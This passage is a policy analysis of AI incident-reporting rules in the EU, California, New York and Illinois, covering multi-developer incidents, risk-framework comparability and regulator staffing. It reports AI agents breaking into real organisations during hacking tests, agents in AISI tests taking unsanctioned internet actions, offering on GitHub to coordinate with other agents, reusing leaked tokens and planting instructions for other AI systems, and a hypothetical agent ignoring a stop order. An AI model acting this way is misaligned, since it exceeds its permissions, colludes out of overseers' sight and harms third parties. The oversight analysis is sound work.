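GovAI goes further than the published summaries of California's plan, recommending that mandatory reports cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, with independent investigations of the most serious ones. It also proposes a trial of safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Without that protection, a wider reporting duty could lead companies to look less carefully for incidents, because they have to report only what they discover and each discovery could expose them to prosecution. A safe harbour reduces this incentive, though it would be hard to defend if it also protected a company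 from claims by people its agents had harmed.

According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. That could give developers a third place to report the same event.

### The case for narrow reporting

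Reason Foundation praises SB 53 for basing its rules on demonstrated risks and leaving companies room to experiment, but worries that the quarterly summaries could become a formality. That criticism would apply more strongly to a duty to report every near miss. A developer running a million agents a day might see thousands of them attempt actions that its safeguards block. If each attempt counted as a loss of control, Cal OES would receive more reports than it could read, most of them about safeguards that had worked.

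Narrow definitions are also easier to enforce. Officials can usually establish whether somebody died, but it is harder to tell whether an agent was "out of control", because that depends partly on what its operator asked it to do. With a 48-hour deadline, a company may have to report that something went wrong before it knows which model was responsible or whether the agents have stopped. Some early reports would be wrong, and SB 53 does not currently require anyone to correct them.

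These objections are good reasons to exclude blocked attempts and to accept a very short first report, with a full one to follow, but they are a much weaker defence of the current threshold. An agent entering another organisation's systems without permission is fairly easy to identify, and far rarer than a blocked attempt. California could add that category to SB 53 without requiring a report every time an agent misreads its instructions. It would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches. It would cover the RubyGems case only if the agents got in, and it would exclude much of the activity on DseWiki, because anyone may edit a wiki.

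## Incidents that involve several developers

The receiving office may not notice when two accurate reports describe the same event. Both laws make such reports hard to link because each developer reports separately and only on its own models. Article 55(1)(c), as quoted by act legal, requires the provider to report serious incidents, and the Code's deadlines run from when a developer learns that its own model was involved. Under SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, a frontier developer's duty covers only critical safety incidents that involve its own frontier models. Neither law provides for a joint report or requires a developer to mention another company's model.

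### What each developer owes in a joint incident

In July 2026, models from two companies interacted while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to work with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents used them. OpenAI (2026) adds that Sol used a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public. AISI treats the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, not separate incidents.

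AISI found no real-world harm, so probably neither company had to file a report under either law. If the agents had wrecked a real software project, each company might have had to file a report with the AI Office on its own model. Anthropic's report could have described an abandoned token and OpenAI's report a borrowed one, and an official would have had to guess that they were the same token. AISI could see the connection because it ran both models and had all the logs. As an evaluator, it has no duty under either law to report what it saw.

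A model can also attack through another company's product. AISI found that an agent had tried to plant malicious instructions where other AI systems might pick them up and follow them. Suppose this had worked, and a coding assistant running on a second developer's model had erased a manufacturer's only copy of its designs. The AI Act covers harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly", so both developers could have to report the incident. The second developer would probably hear about it from its customer, but the first might never find out, because the evidence would be in that customer's logs. In California, neither would normally have to report it, because nobody was hurt.

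When a contractor's mistake affects several developers, each developer must report only the harm its own model caused. The contractor doesn't have to report anything, since it didn't develop any of the models.

### The breaches during Irregular's tests

Irregular is an Israeli startup with roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, and it tests how well the largest developers' models can hack. In a typical exercise, a model must break into a simulated network and find hidden information. In 2026, some of these simulations had an internet connection that they should not have had, and models from four developers used it to break into real systems.

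The table draws on Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026); OpenAI's statement; Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026); and Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

| Developer | What its models broke into | When it became public | Known contact with a regulator |
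|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Systems of three organisations | 30 July | Briefed the Commission before going public |
| OpenAI | One website | 4 August | Briefed the Commission by 31 July, possibly only on Hugging Face |
| Meta | A third-party service | First week of August | None confirmed |
| Google | Systems of three companies | 18 September | None confirmed |

Commission officials describing the briefings said that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them "bilaterally", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A briefing is not necessarily a formal incident report, and the officials left open whether they would follow up formally. According to ECO, Virkkunen later told Portuguese journalists that both companies had reported incidents, but it is unclear whether those reports covered the Irregular tests. Cal OES keeps its filings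 confidential, but SB 53 probably didn't require a report, because none of the four companies is known to have injured anyone.

By the end of July, the contractor Irregular knew about a problem across several developers that the public pieced together over the next seven weeks. Anthropic began reviewing its old test runs on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. On 27 July it told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. Meta also learned of its case from Irregular, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*.

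After the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, the AI Office sent information requests to more than 30 companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Virkkunen said the requests covered external evaluation, among other subjects (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If the office asked every company to name its evaluators, the answers would show which companies share a contractor.

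### What the accounts show together

Anthropic reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had attacked a real organisation. It groups the six runs into three incidents and attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. An official who had only this report would see one company that had communicated badly with one supplier, and might reasonably ask Anthropic to check its suppliers more carefully.

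At the time, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Its caution was justified because the two incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents had reached Hugging Face by exploiting an unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's models had used a connection that was already open. The pattern appeared only when OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed breaches involving the same contractor. Constantin points out that four laboratories losing control of four models would be evidence of what models can do, whereas one faulty test environment is a problem with managing suppliers.

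The accounts also disagree about how many test scenarios were involved. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario and describes the later disclosures as "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic writes that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Both could be right if there were two faults. One was the open connection, which affected several exercises. The other, which Irregular's post mostly discusses, was a fictional company name that matched a real internet domain. An official who relied on that post alone might consider the matter closed once Irregular had withdrawn the exercise that used the name.

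The number of victims is uncertain for a similar reason. The developers' figures add up to eight, with three each for Anthropic and Google and one each for OpenAI and Meta. But Irregular writes that models from several of its customers targeted the same domain, so some of the eight are probably the same organisation. If all the other developers' victims were among Anthropic's, there would be only three. The public statements don't name the victims, so outsiders cannot work out the total.

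A fault can also be too rare for one company to notice. Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Suppose the rate was exactly 1 in 10,000 and four developers each ran 5,000 simulations. Each developer would have about a 39% chance of at least one breach, but the chance of at least one among all four would be about 86%. A developer with no breach would have nothing to report, even though its models had run in the same faulty environment.

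### Several models under SB 53's thresholds

SB 53's thresholds for catastrophic risk, such as $1 billion in property damage, apply to a "single incident". When several developers' models are involved, whether the harm meets a threshold can therefore depend on whether it counts as one incident or several.

Suppose a contractor's faulty connection lets four companies' models each destroy $300 million of data. Each loss is well below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but if the four count as one incident, the total is $1.2 billion, and each developer's model arguably made a material contribution to it. Irregular's description of its own case would support counting them as one. A contractor that calls several breaches one incident may make them sound less serious, but doing so could also help them qualify as a catastrophe under SB 53.

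Even on that reading, the developers might not realise they had to report. Each would know about its own $300 million. It could learn the total only from the other three, the contractor or the news, and SB 53 doesn't require it to ask.

A second difficulty with joint cases is that the law excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". Another company's AI model presumably counts as software. Suppose one developer's agent finds the password to a payment network and posts it online, and another developer's agent uses it to steal $2 billion. Both developers could argue that the exclusion applies to them, the first because its agent stole nothing and the second because its agent could not have got in without the password.

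The main definition already requires a material contribution, so the exclusion is less of a loophole than it may look. A contribution can be material without being the only or main one, so both agents in the payment example probably qualify. The test is hard to apply in practice because each developer judges its own model's contribution from its own logs, and neither set of logs covers the whole theft.

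These two clauses affect the categories that depend on catastrophic risk. In California, a developer must still report a loss of control that causes a death or an injury, regardless of how many models were involved. The EU's definition also sets no minimum total. When an incident involves several developers, the EU's rules are therefore more likely than California's to produce several reports on it, and California's are more likely to produce none.

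### What linking the reports would take

Officials could link reports more reliably if they had four things, but the two reporting forms provide little or none of each. The table's entries for the EU template are based on the list in the Code's Commitment 9, which the template follows.

| What linkage needs | EU template | SB 53's reporting form |
|---|---|---|
| A shared incident number | Not on the list | Not among the required items |
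| Names of other companies involved | Only if the developer includes them in the chain of events or the root cause | Only if the developer includes them in its short description |
| Reports from contractors, hosts and victims | No, it is for model providers | They can file as members of the public, but have no duty to |
| A way to remove duplicates | Partly, from dates and model names | Partly, from dates |

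The simplest addition would be a shared case number. The office would assign it to the first report of an event, and anyone who later reported the same event would cite it. Later filers would need to know about the first report, so the office would sometimes have to tell a developer that a related case existed, which it could do without naming the other developer.

Without such a number, a database can also count one event twice. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards has two entries for Anthropic's three breaches. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) dates from 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed them. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) followed on 1 September and adds the company's response. Counting entries gives two events, whereas Anthropic counts three and Irregular more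 or less treats them as one. The European Commission wants incident monitoring under the AI Act to align with the OECD's framework where possible, but it would be better not to copy the duplicate entries.

Requiring contractors to report would probably be the most useful change, because Irregular was the first to know that several developers had the same problem. Irregular also had commercial reasons to say little. In August it declined to tell Martin whether any other clients had been affected, and The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that its later post did not specify how many incidents had occurred. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the company of making several compromises sound like one. Irregular's post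 says the company had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly. The Blaze dates that post to 14 August, five weeks before Google confirmed its own case.

A reasonable objection to this duty is that some developers might do more testing in-house if every contractor had to report their failures to a regulator. A narrow duty would reduce that risk. The contractor could tell the AI Office or Cal OES only that a fault had affected real systems and which clients had used the faulty environment, and leave the details to the developers.

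Requiring victims to report incidents would achieve less. Anthropic reached two of its three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Hosts such as GitHub may see more, since several developers' agents can leave traces on the same site, but hosts often cannot tell which developer's agents left them.

### Four filings with one cause

Suppose that in spring 2028 the AI Office receives one incident report from each of four invented companies, including Tessel, the developer in the Rotterdam example.

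| Developer | Filed | What its model did | Victims | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessel | 6 March | Copied a courier firm's customer records | 1 | A test network had internet access |
| Orrin | 14 March | Logged in to a company's website with a leaked password | 1 | The model's instructions were unclear |
| Brask | 2 April | Broke into two companies' databases | 2 | The model took real systems for simulated ones |
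| Calder | 25 April | Took passwords from an outside service | 1 | A supplier made an error |

Someone who adds up the table would count four incidents, five victims and four causes. The only sign in the table that the reports are related is that the last one mentions a supplier.

An official then asks each developer who ran the test and which outside domains its model reached. All four name the same contractor, Redfern, and list the courier firm's domain. Brask's model also reached a dental laboratory. These answers link the four developers to one faulty network and two victims. Redfern confirms that it opened the connection by mistake on 9 February and names a fifth client that used the same network. That client's model had also broken into the courier firm, but the client did not have to file a report because the model is below the compute threshold.

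The order of the questions matters. If the official had asked Tessel on 6 March who ran its test, and Redfern had supplied its client list within a week, the office would have known to contact Calder six weeks before Calder filed.

The official gives the case one number but keeps the four reports separate under it. The logs show that all four models recognised that the courier firm was real. Orrin's and Calder's models then stopped, while Tessel's and Brask's carried on. Merging the reports into a single entry about Redfern's network would have removed this difference from the count.

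## Why the developers' submissions are hard to compare

Most of what developers submit is hard to compare because safety frameworks, Model Reports and internal-use summaries mainly record a company's own judgment of how dangerous its models are, and each company uses its own scale. Incident reports are easier to compare. A break-in at a courier firm is the same kind of event whichever developer's model carried it out, so an official who has linked the reports about Redfern's network can at least count break-ins. Incident reports still have a milder version of the same problem, which may get worse in January 2027, when New York and Illinois start collecting them too.

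### Which risks each list includes

Two companies can follow the same steps and still assess different risks. CSIS compared nine sets of rules for frontier AI and found wide agreement that a company should write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. It also cites a 2025 University of Oxford study that found company frameworks largely in line with the EU's Code of Practice.

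The table compares the Code and SB 53 with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. It shows the company frameworks as they stood at the end of September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

| Risk | The Code | SB 53 | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (May 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
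|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Has levels | Has levels | Has a level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | Under study, no levels | Has levels | Has a level |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Has levels | Under study, no levels | Has a level |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Levels only for AI that improves itself | Levels only for AI that does AI research | Exploratory levels |
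| Harmful manipulation | Yes | No | Handled outside the framework | No levels | Has a level |

The top row is the only one in which every column has an entry that officials could begin to compare. In the bottom row, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own five months later. A chart of the risks that companies track would give the impression that manipulation had become less dangerous at OpenAI and more dangerous at Google DeepMind, though neither change means that.

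The Code partly corrects for this, because its signatories must assess all four of its risks whatever their own frameworks contain. They then have to explain how their frameworks correspond to the Code. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI did this for its safety work in July 2026. Such explanations will help officials, but each company writes its own, and two companies could match the same practice to different commitments.

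California has no equivalent list of assessments to translate into. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk but sets no minimum for what a framework must do about it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants a stronger federal law, points out that a company could comply while in effect promising almost nothing, and could drop a promise by publishing a new version of its framework. A company's risk level may therefore change because the model changed or because the framework did.

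### Biological risk on three scales

Even when all three companies track a risk, their levels for it differ. Biological weapons are a good test because all three released a model near their own threshold within about ten weeks in 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that several companies announced increased biological risks that year.

| Company and level | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do | What the company concluded |
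|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "CBRN-3" | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Claude Opus 4, May 2025: could not rule the level out, so it applied the matching safeguards |
| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with basic relevant training | Create a known biological or chemical threat | ChatGPT agent, July 2025: treated it as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence |
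| Google DeepMind, "CBRN uplift 1" | People with few resources | Carry out scientific procedures that make mass casualties substantially more likely | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025: reached an early-warning threshold below the level itself |

The definitions differ enough that developers could classify the same model differently. For example, a model might be able to guide a chemistry student through making a toxin but give no help with spreading it. Under the wording above, OpenAI would probably rate this model High. Anthropic could conclude that it had not reached CBRN-3, which includes deploying the weapon. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether help with making the toxin, but not with spreading it, makes mass casualties more likely.

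The developers also mean different things when they say a model has "reached" a threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each found that their model was close enough to the threshold to worry them, but they had different procedures for that situation. OpenAI and Anthropic acted as if the model had crossed the threshold, while Google DeepMind had a separate warning threshold for models approaching it. An official recording whether each model had reached the threshold would have to enter yes for OpenAI, undetermined for Anthropic and no for Google DeepMind. The resulting table would make Google DeepMind's model look the safest of the three only because the companies' procedures differed.

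Matching the companies' levels by rank would not help, because OpenAI and Anthropic each had a higher biological level than the one in the table, while Google DeepMind had only one biological level. Google DeepMind's highest level therefore roughly matched the other two companies' lower one.

The evidence behind a level also varies. Companies use written tests of biological knowledge, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and trials with volunteers. In one of Anthropic's trials, plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high when written by people using Claude Opus 4 as when written by people who had only the internet. This ratio measures "uplift", the help a model provides beyond what people could get without it.

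Uplift depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. OpenAI's definition of High compares the model with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. With invented numbers, suppose 5% of novices could complete some dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 15% with the free AI models of today, and 20% with a new model:

- against the tools of 2021, uplift = 20 / 5 = 4;
- against today's free models, uplift = 20 / 15 ≈ 1.3.

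One company could report that a model quadruples the danger and another that the same model adds a third, because they use different baselines. Both baselines are sensible, since the older one measures how much danger AI has added in total and the newer one measures how much this release adds. SB 53 leans towards the older baseline, since it excludes information that is publicly available from sources other than foundation models but does not exclude information that another company's model would have provided.

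Companies may also change what they do at a given level because of their competitors. The Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office and the Code's signatories discuss how to carry out the Code, discussed this at its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a company might push ahead because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

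A marginal-risk clause means that two models at the same risk level might have different safeguards. It also gives the AI Office a reason to compare companies' files, because an official can't decide whether a company used the clause properly without knowing how unsafe the competitor's model was. The best evidence for that may be in the competitor's Model Report.

### Forecasts of the next risk tier

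The Code's chapter by Samwald and colleagues also requires each signatory to forecast when it will have a model above the highest risk tier that any of its models has reached. The signatory can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and how uncertain it is. It may, but need not, draw on aggregate forecasts and surveys produced with other developers.

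An aggregate forecast would be among the most useful things officials could get from these documents, because it would tell them how long they had to prepare. But they can't simply average the companies' forecasts, which predict different events. If one company expects to reach its next biological tier in March 2027, another in September and a third the following January, the average falls in August 2027, but that date is not a forecast of any event.

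A common milestone would fix this. For example, the AI Office could describe one specific laboratory task and ask each company for the probability that it will have a model able to guide a novice through it by the end of 2027. Suppose three companies answer 40%, 30% and 20%. Officials would mostly want to know the chance that at least one of them gets there, and if the companies' progress is independent, that is

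**1 − (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.664, or about 66%.**

Their progress is unlikely to be independent, because they buy similar chips and read the same research. If the slower companies could succeed only when the fastest one did, the chance would be 40%. No single company could work out where between 40% and 66% the true chance lies. The AI Office could at least examine the reasons behind each forecast and check whether all three depended on the same assumption, such as the arrival of a new generation of chips.

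Companies may be reluctant to show competitors when they expect a breakthrough. They could send their answers to the AI Office separately and receive only the combined figure, although with three companies, each might use its own answer to infer a good deal about the others'. The Taskforce would be a natural place to agree on milestones. Its members would have to accept that some milestones will be poor measures of danger, since a company's models might complete an agreed task without becoming much more dangerous, or become more dangerous before they can complete it.

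### New York and Illinois

Incident reports should be easier to compare than risk levels because they describe events that have happened, but American developers will soon be submitting them under three state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares those laws.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must register with the state and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) will oversee them. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Registration gives New York a list of the companies that should be filing, which California lacks.

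Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. CSIS gives the law's usual reporting deadline as 15 days, the same as California's. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Illinois also requires yearly independent audits, which can establish whether a company applied its own risk levels properly but won't make those levels match other companies'.

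The state laws are closer to each other than to the EU's. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes them as a set that looks deliberately coordinated, with shared scope, definitions and core obligations, and as moving American regulation towards something comparable to the AI Act. This fairly describes their general design, but the differences are clearer when a developer has to report the same accident under all four systems.

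### One accident in four filings

Suppose Tessel has grown enough to fall under all four laws. An agent built on its newest model runs the robots in an Antwerp warehouse. On 1 March 2027 a supervisor orders the agent to stop, but the robots keep moving and one crushes a worker's hand. Tessel learns the same day that its model was involved.

| Recipient | Report due | Likely classification | Main contents |
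|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 16 March | Serious harm to a person's health | Harm, model, chain of events and response, with the root cause to follow |
| New York | 4 March | Loss of control causing injury | Probably a short description, as in California |
| California | 16 March | Loss of control causing injury | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether use was internal |
| Illinois | 16 March | Loss of control causing injury | Probably a short description, as in California |

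The entries for New York and Illinois assume that the shared definitions lead to similar forms.

European reports classify an incident by the harm it caused, while California reports classify it mainly by what the model did. Officials cannot convert one classification into the other without reading the full description of each incident. EU officials could not use a list of deaths, injuries and damaged property to count how often models escaped human control in 2027. California officials could count losses of control, but they would miss the many harms that models cause while working as intended.

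The classification also depends on Tessel's lawyers. If they decided that the agent had only misunderstood the stop command, California would not count the accident, and the other two states probably would not either, but the EU still would. If the worker had died, the EU deadline would be earlier, on 11 March, but the American deadlines would not change.

Reports of the same incident can differ because they are due at different times. On 4 March Tessel might know only that the robots had not stopped. By 16 March its engineers could have traced the fault to the way the model ranks conflicting instructions. Unless Tessel updated its first report, New York would have the accident on file without a cause, while California could have the cause. Someone comparing the two states' files might wrongly conclude that New York had more unexplained incidents.

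Even the stated causes may not be equally reliable. LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the three state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep. One company might name a cause after studying its logs for three weeks, and another after an engineer's guess at a meeting, yet both would enter it in the same field of a form. Adding a field for how the developer established the cause would let officials tell these cases apart, and would lengthen each report by perhaps a sentence.

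### Common forms and common tests

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has already designed a common form. Its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, published in February 2025, sets out 29 items of information about an incident, seven of them mandatory. The 29 items cover the harm, the people affected, the economic setting and the AI system itself. The OECD also distinguishes an incident, in which an AI system has led to harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. A developer could therefore report an AI agent's failed break-in as a hazard, without claiming that it had hurt anyone.

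If Brussels and the three states adopted the OECD's items, officials could combine basic facts without changing any law's definition of a reportable event. But the OECD built its framework for AI incidents of every kind, from biased hiring software to car crashes, so for frontier models officials would want to add details that rarely matter for other AI systems, such as whether the model was in testing, whether its safeguards were switched on, and how it got out of its test environment. Each regulator might add its own version of these details, and the forms would begin to diverge again.

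Aviation authorities in different countries sort occurrences with a shared classification, so a common form is possible across borders. Most of the cost of setting one up would come in the first years, when officials have to agree on the categories and companies have to change their internal records. Companies would recover some of that money later. Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complained of a "costly compliance landscape" when state laws conflict, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Her complaint is less persuasive here because she was mainly worried about startups, and most of the duties in these three laws fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. But large companies would also prefer to fill in one form instead of four.

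States could exchange the completed forms without a new system. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel to other states. Setting up a shared channel would be a good time to agree on a shared form, though offices can exchange confidential reports even if they classify them differently.

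Common capability thresholds are more ambitious. In November 2026 Canada, France and four other governments, along with ten AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the signatories agreed to develop and adhere to common technical standards. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Without Google, a common biological threshold would leave out one of the three companies compared above. California's recommendations of 18 November also include safety and security standards for developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

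An easier approach is to let companies keep their own levels and have them all run a small set of common tests. Examination boards do something similar when they put a few of the same questions in two exams to find out which was harder. Suppose one company rates its model High and another rates its model below its own lowest threshold, but the first model completes 22 of 40 common biology tasks and the second completes 31. Officials would then know not to treat the two labels as a ranking, and could ask the second company why it set its lowest threshold so high, though they still wouldn't know how dangerous either model was.

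An independent body would have to keep common tests secret and replace them regularly, however. Companies might train their models to do well or badly on the tests, better models eventually complete every task, and a published biological test could itself help an attacker. New York's new Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, might be able to do this work, since The Paypers reports that it will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and is backed by $55 million in donations and capital.

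### The risk of settling the categories too early

A serious objection to standardising the submissions now is that the people designing the form might choose the wrong categories. If California had given developers a fixed list of incident types in January 2026, the list might well have had no entry for hundreds of agents leaving a cybersecurity test and attacking another company. Officials would then have counted the year's most important incident under "other". Developers would also have reason to build their monitoring around the list, and might then notice fewer of the incidents it left out.

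In a related argument, AEI calls the state laws' general approach, mandated transparency, the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, argues that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while acting too late can leave society exposed. It counts the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years, which is a reason to take care over the form rather than leave it to chance.

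The objection is much stronger against common capability thresholds than against a common set of facts about incidents. Nobody yet knows which biological or cyber tasks best predict real danger, and competing scales may help to find out. If every company had adopted the same threshold in 2025 and it had missed something important, they would all have missed it. Asking every company for the date, the model, the harm, the other companies involved and the method of detection seems unlikely to be a mistake, because those questions don't depend on any theory of how AI causes harm.

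Causes fall between the two. A list of causes written in 2027 will look dated by 2029, so officials would have to revise it every year. After each revision, they couldn't compare the new counts with earlier ones unless someone classified one year's reports under both the old and new lists. That would take one analyst perhaps a week with a few dozen reports a year, but it would be a large project with several thousand, so the best time to experiment is while there are few reports.

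An agency also needs the legal power to make such revisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants any federal law to let an agency change which incidents companies must report, because Congress can take years to amend a law even when its members agree. The group considers this power less urgent in California, whose legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. Cal OES can already add questions to its form without new legislation.

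## Staff, tools and powers for analysing the reports

Comparing developers' reports requires analysts and often follow-up questions to the developers. The AI Office has a specialist safety unit and can demand documents and test models. Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send it, but SB 53 does not explicitly empower it to ask for more information. Pooling a few dozen incident reports a year is a fairly small job, so it should not need a large staff.

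### How much work synthesis takes

An official first triages each new report by checking that it is complete and deciding how urgent it is. Analysts then code the incident by labelling its harm, its cause and how the developer discovered it, so that they can count incidents of each kind. Ideally, two analysts code each report separately, because how often they disagree shows how reliable the counts are. Analysts also send developers follow-up questions, look for causes that incidents share and estimate trends.

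Suppose that in one year the AI Office receives initial reports on 60 serious incidents, two follow-up reports on each, and 40 Model Reports, including updates. The hours in the table are guesses.

| Task | Quantity | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage of initial incident reports | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Coding by two analysts, who then settle disagreements | 60 | 6 | 360 |
| Follow-up questions on two-thirds of the incidents | 40 | 10 | 400 |
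| Reading intermediate and final reports | 120 | 3 | 360 |
| Monthly searches for shared causes | 12 | 20 | 240 |
| Extracting comparable facts from Model Reports | 40 | 30 | 1,200 |
| Quarterly trend estimates | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| Total | | | 3,080 |

If an official works about 1,600 hours a year, this is a job for two people.

The estimate leaves out the most time-consuming task, checking whether the companies' reports are true. If a proper review of one Model Report took 300 hours, 40 reports would take 12,000 hours, or a year's work for seven to eight people. This checking is part of supervising individual firms, but without it the pooled table would contain only the companies' own claims.

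A wider definition of a reportable incident would also raise the estimate. With 600 incidents instead of 60, the hours in the first four rows would grow tenfold and the total would reach 14,240 hours, or about nine people. That total is optimistic because it assumes that the searches for shared causes would take no longer. The number of possible pairs of reports would rise from 1,770 to 179,700, so analysts would need software to suggest which pairs to read.

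Extra staff cannot remove the random variation in incident counts, which limits how well trends can be estimated. If incidents happen independently at a constant underlying rate of 60 a year, the count will fall between about 45 and 75 in most years. A rise from 60 to 70 would therefore be weak evidence that the underlying rate had changed. The true range is probably wider, because one faulty test network can cause several incidents at once.

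California's workload would be much smaller. Six incident reports would take 108 hours, at the same 18 hours each for triage, coding and questions. Thirty-two internal-use summaries would take 256 hours, at eight hours each, and the yearly report would take perhaps 150. The total of 514 hours is about a third of one person's working year, though that person would need to understand subjects as different as hacking and virology.

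### People and money at the AI Office

Before enforcement began, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández said in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, and that most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

Other counts of the office's staff differ. The European Commission's page on the office lists more than 125 staff, and The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* used about the same number in October 2026. That figure is probably out of date, because Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* had already reported it in autumn 2025. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people. Forkast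 describes what may be the same recruitment as 40 contract staff, including technology specialists and lawyers, and expects a total of about 165. That total is right only if the office started with about 125 staff, since adding 40 to 140 would give about 180.

Fewer staff work on advanced models, and their number is also disputed. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech site AI Founders, puts the enforcement team at 36 officials when the new powers took effect, and reports that eight think tanks asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030. It expects enforcement to be selective and to respond to complaints because the team is so small.

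Two analysts would be about a twentieth of the safety unit, so the office could spare them to pool the reports. But everyone in the unit has other work, and a case with a deadline will usually take priority over a search for patterns that nobody has requested. The Commission's page lists six units, including "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance", but none for incident data, though a team inside one of them may do this work. The public statements are mostly about single cases. In September, for example, Regnier said the Commission was examining OpenAI's report on DseWiki, according to ABC Color.

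The AI Office has had trouble hiring. Transformer found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. Recruits must also be EU citizens, and hiring takes months. The UK's AI Security Institute, which can hire most nationalities for many technical posts, had about 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them in technical roles. It began with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, according to Center for Future Generations figures cited by Transformer. The comparison slightly favours the British institute because it has no AI law to enforce. The European figure also predates the 2026 hiring.

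The European Commission took more than a year and a half to fill the important post of lead scientific adviser. Applications closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, at the end of July 2026. He researches how to verify and control AI systems, and will support the testing and evaluation of models, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The announcement also mentions the 60 experts on the scientific panel, but not the analysis of incident reports.

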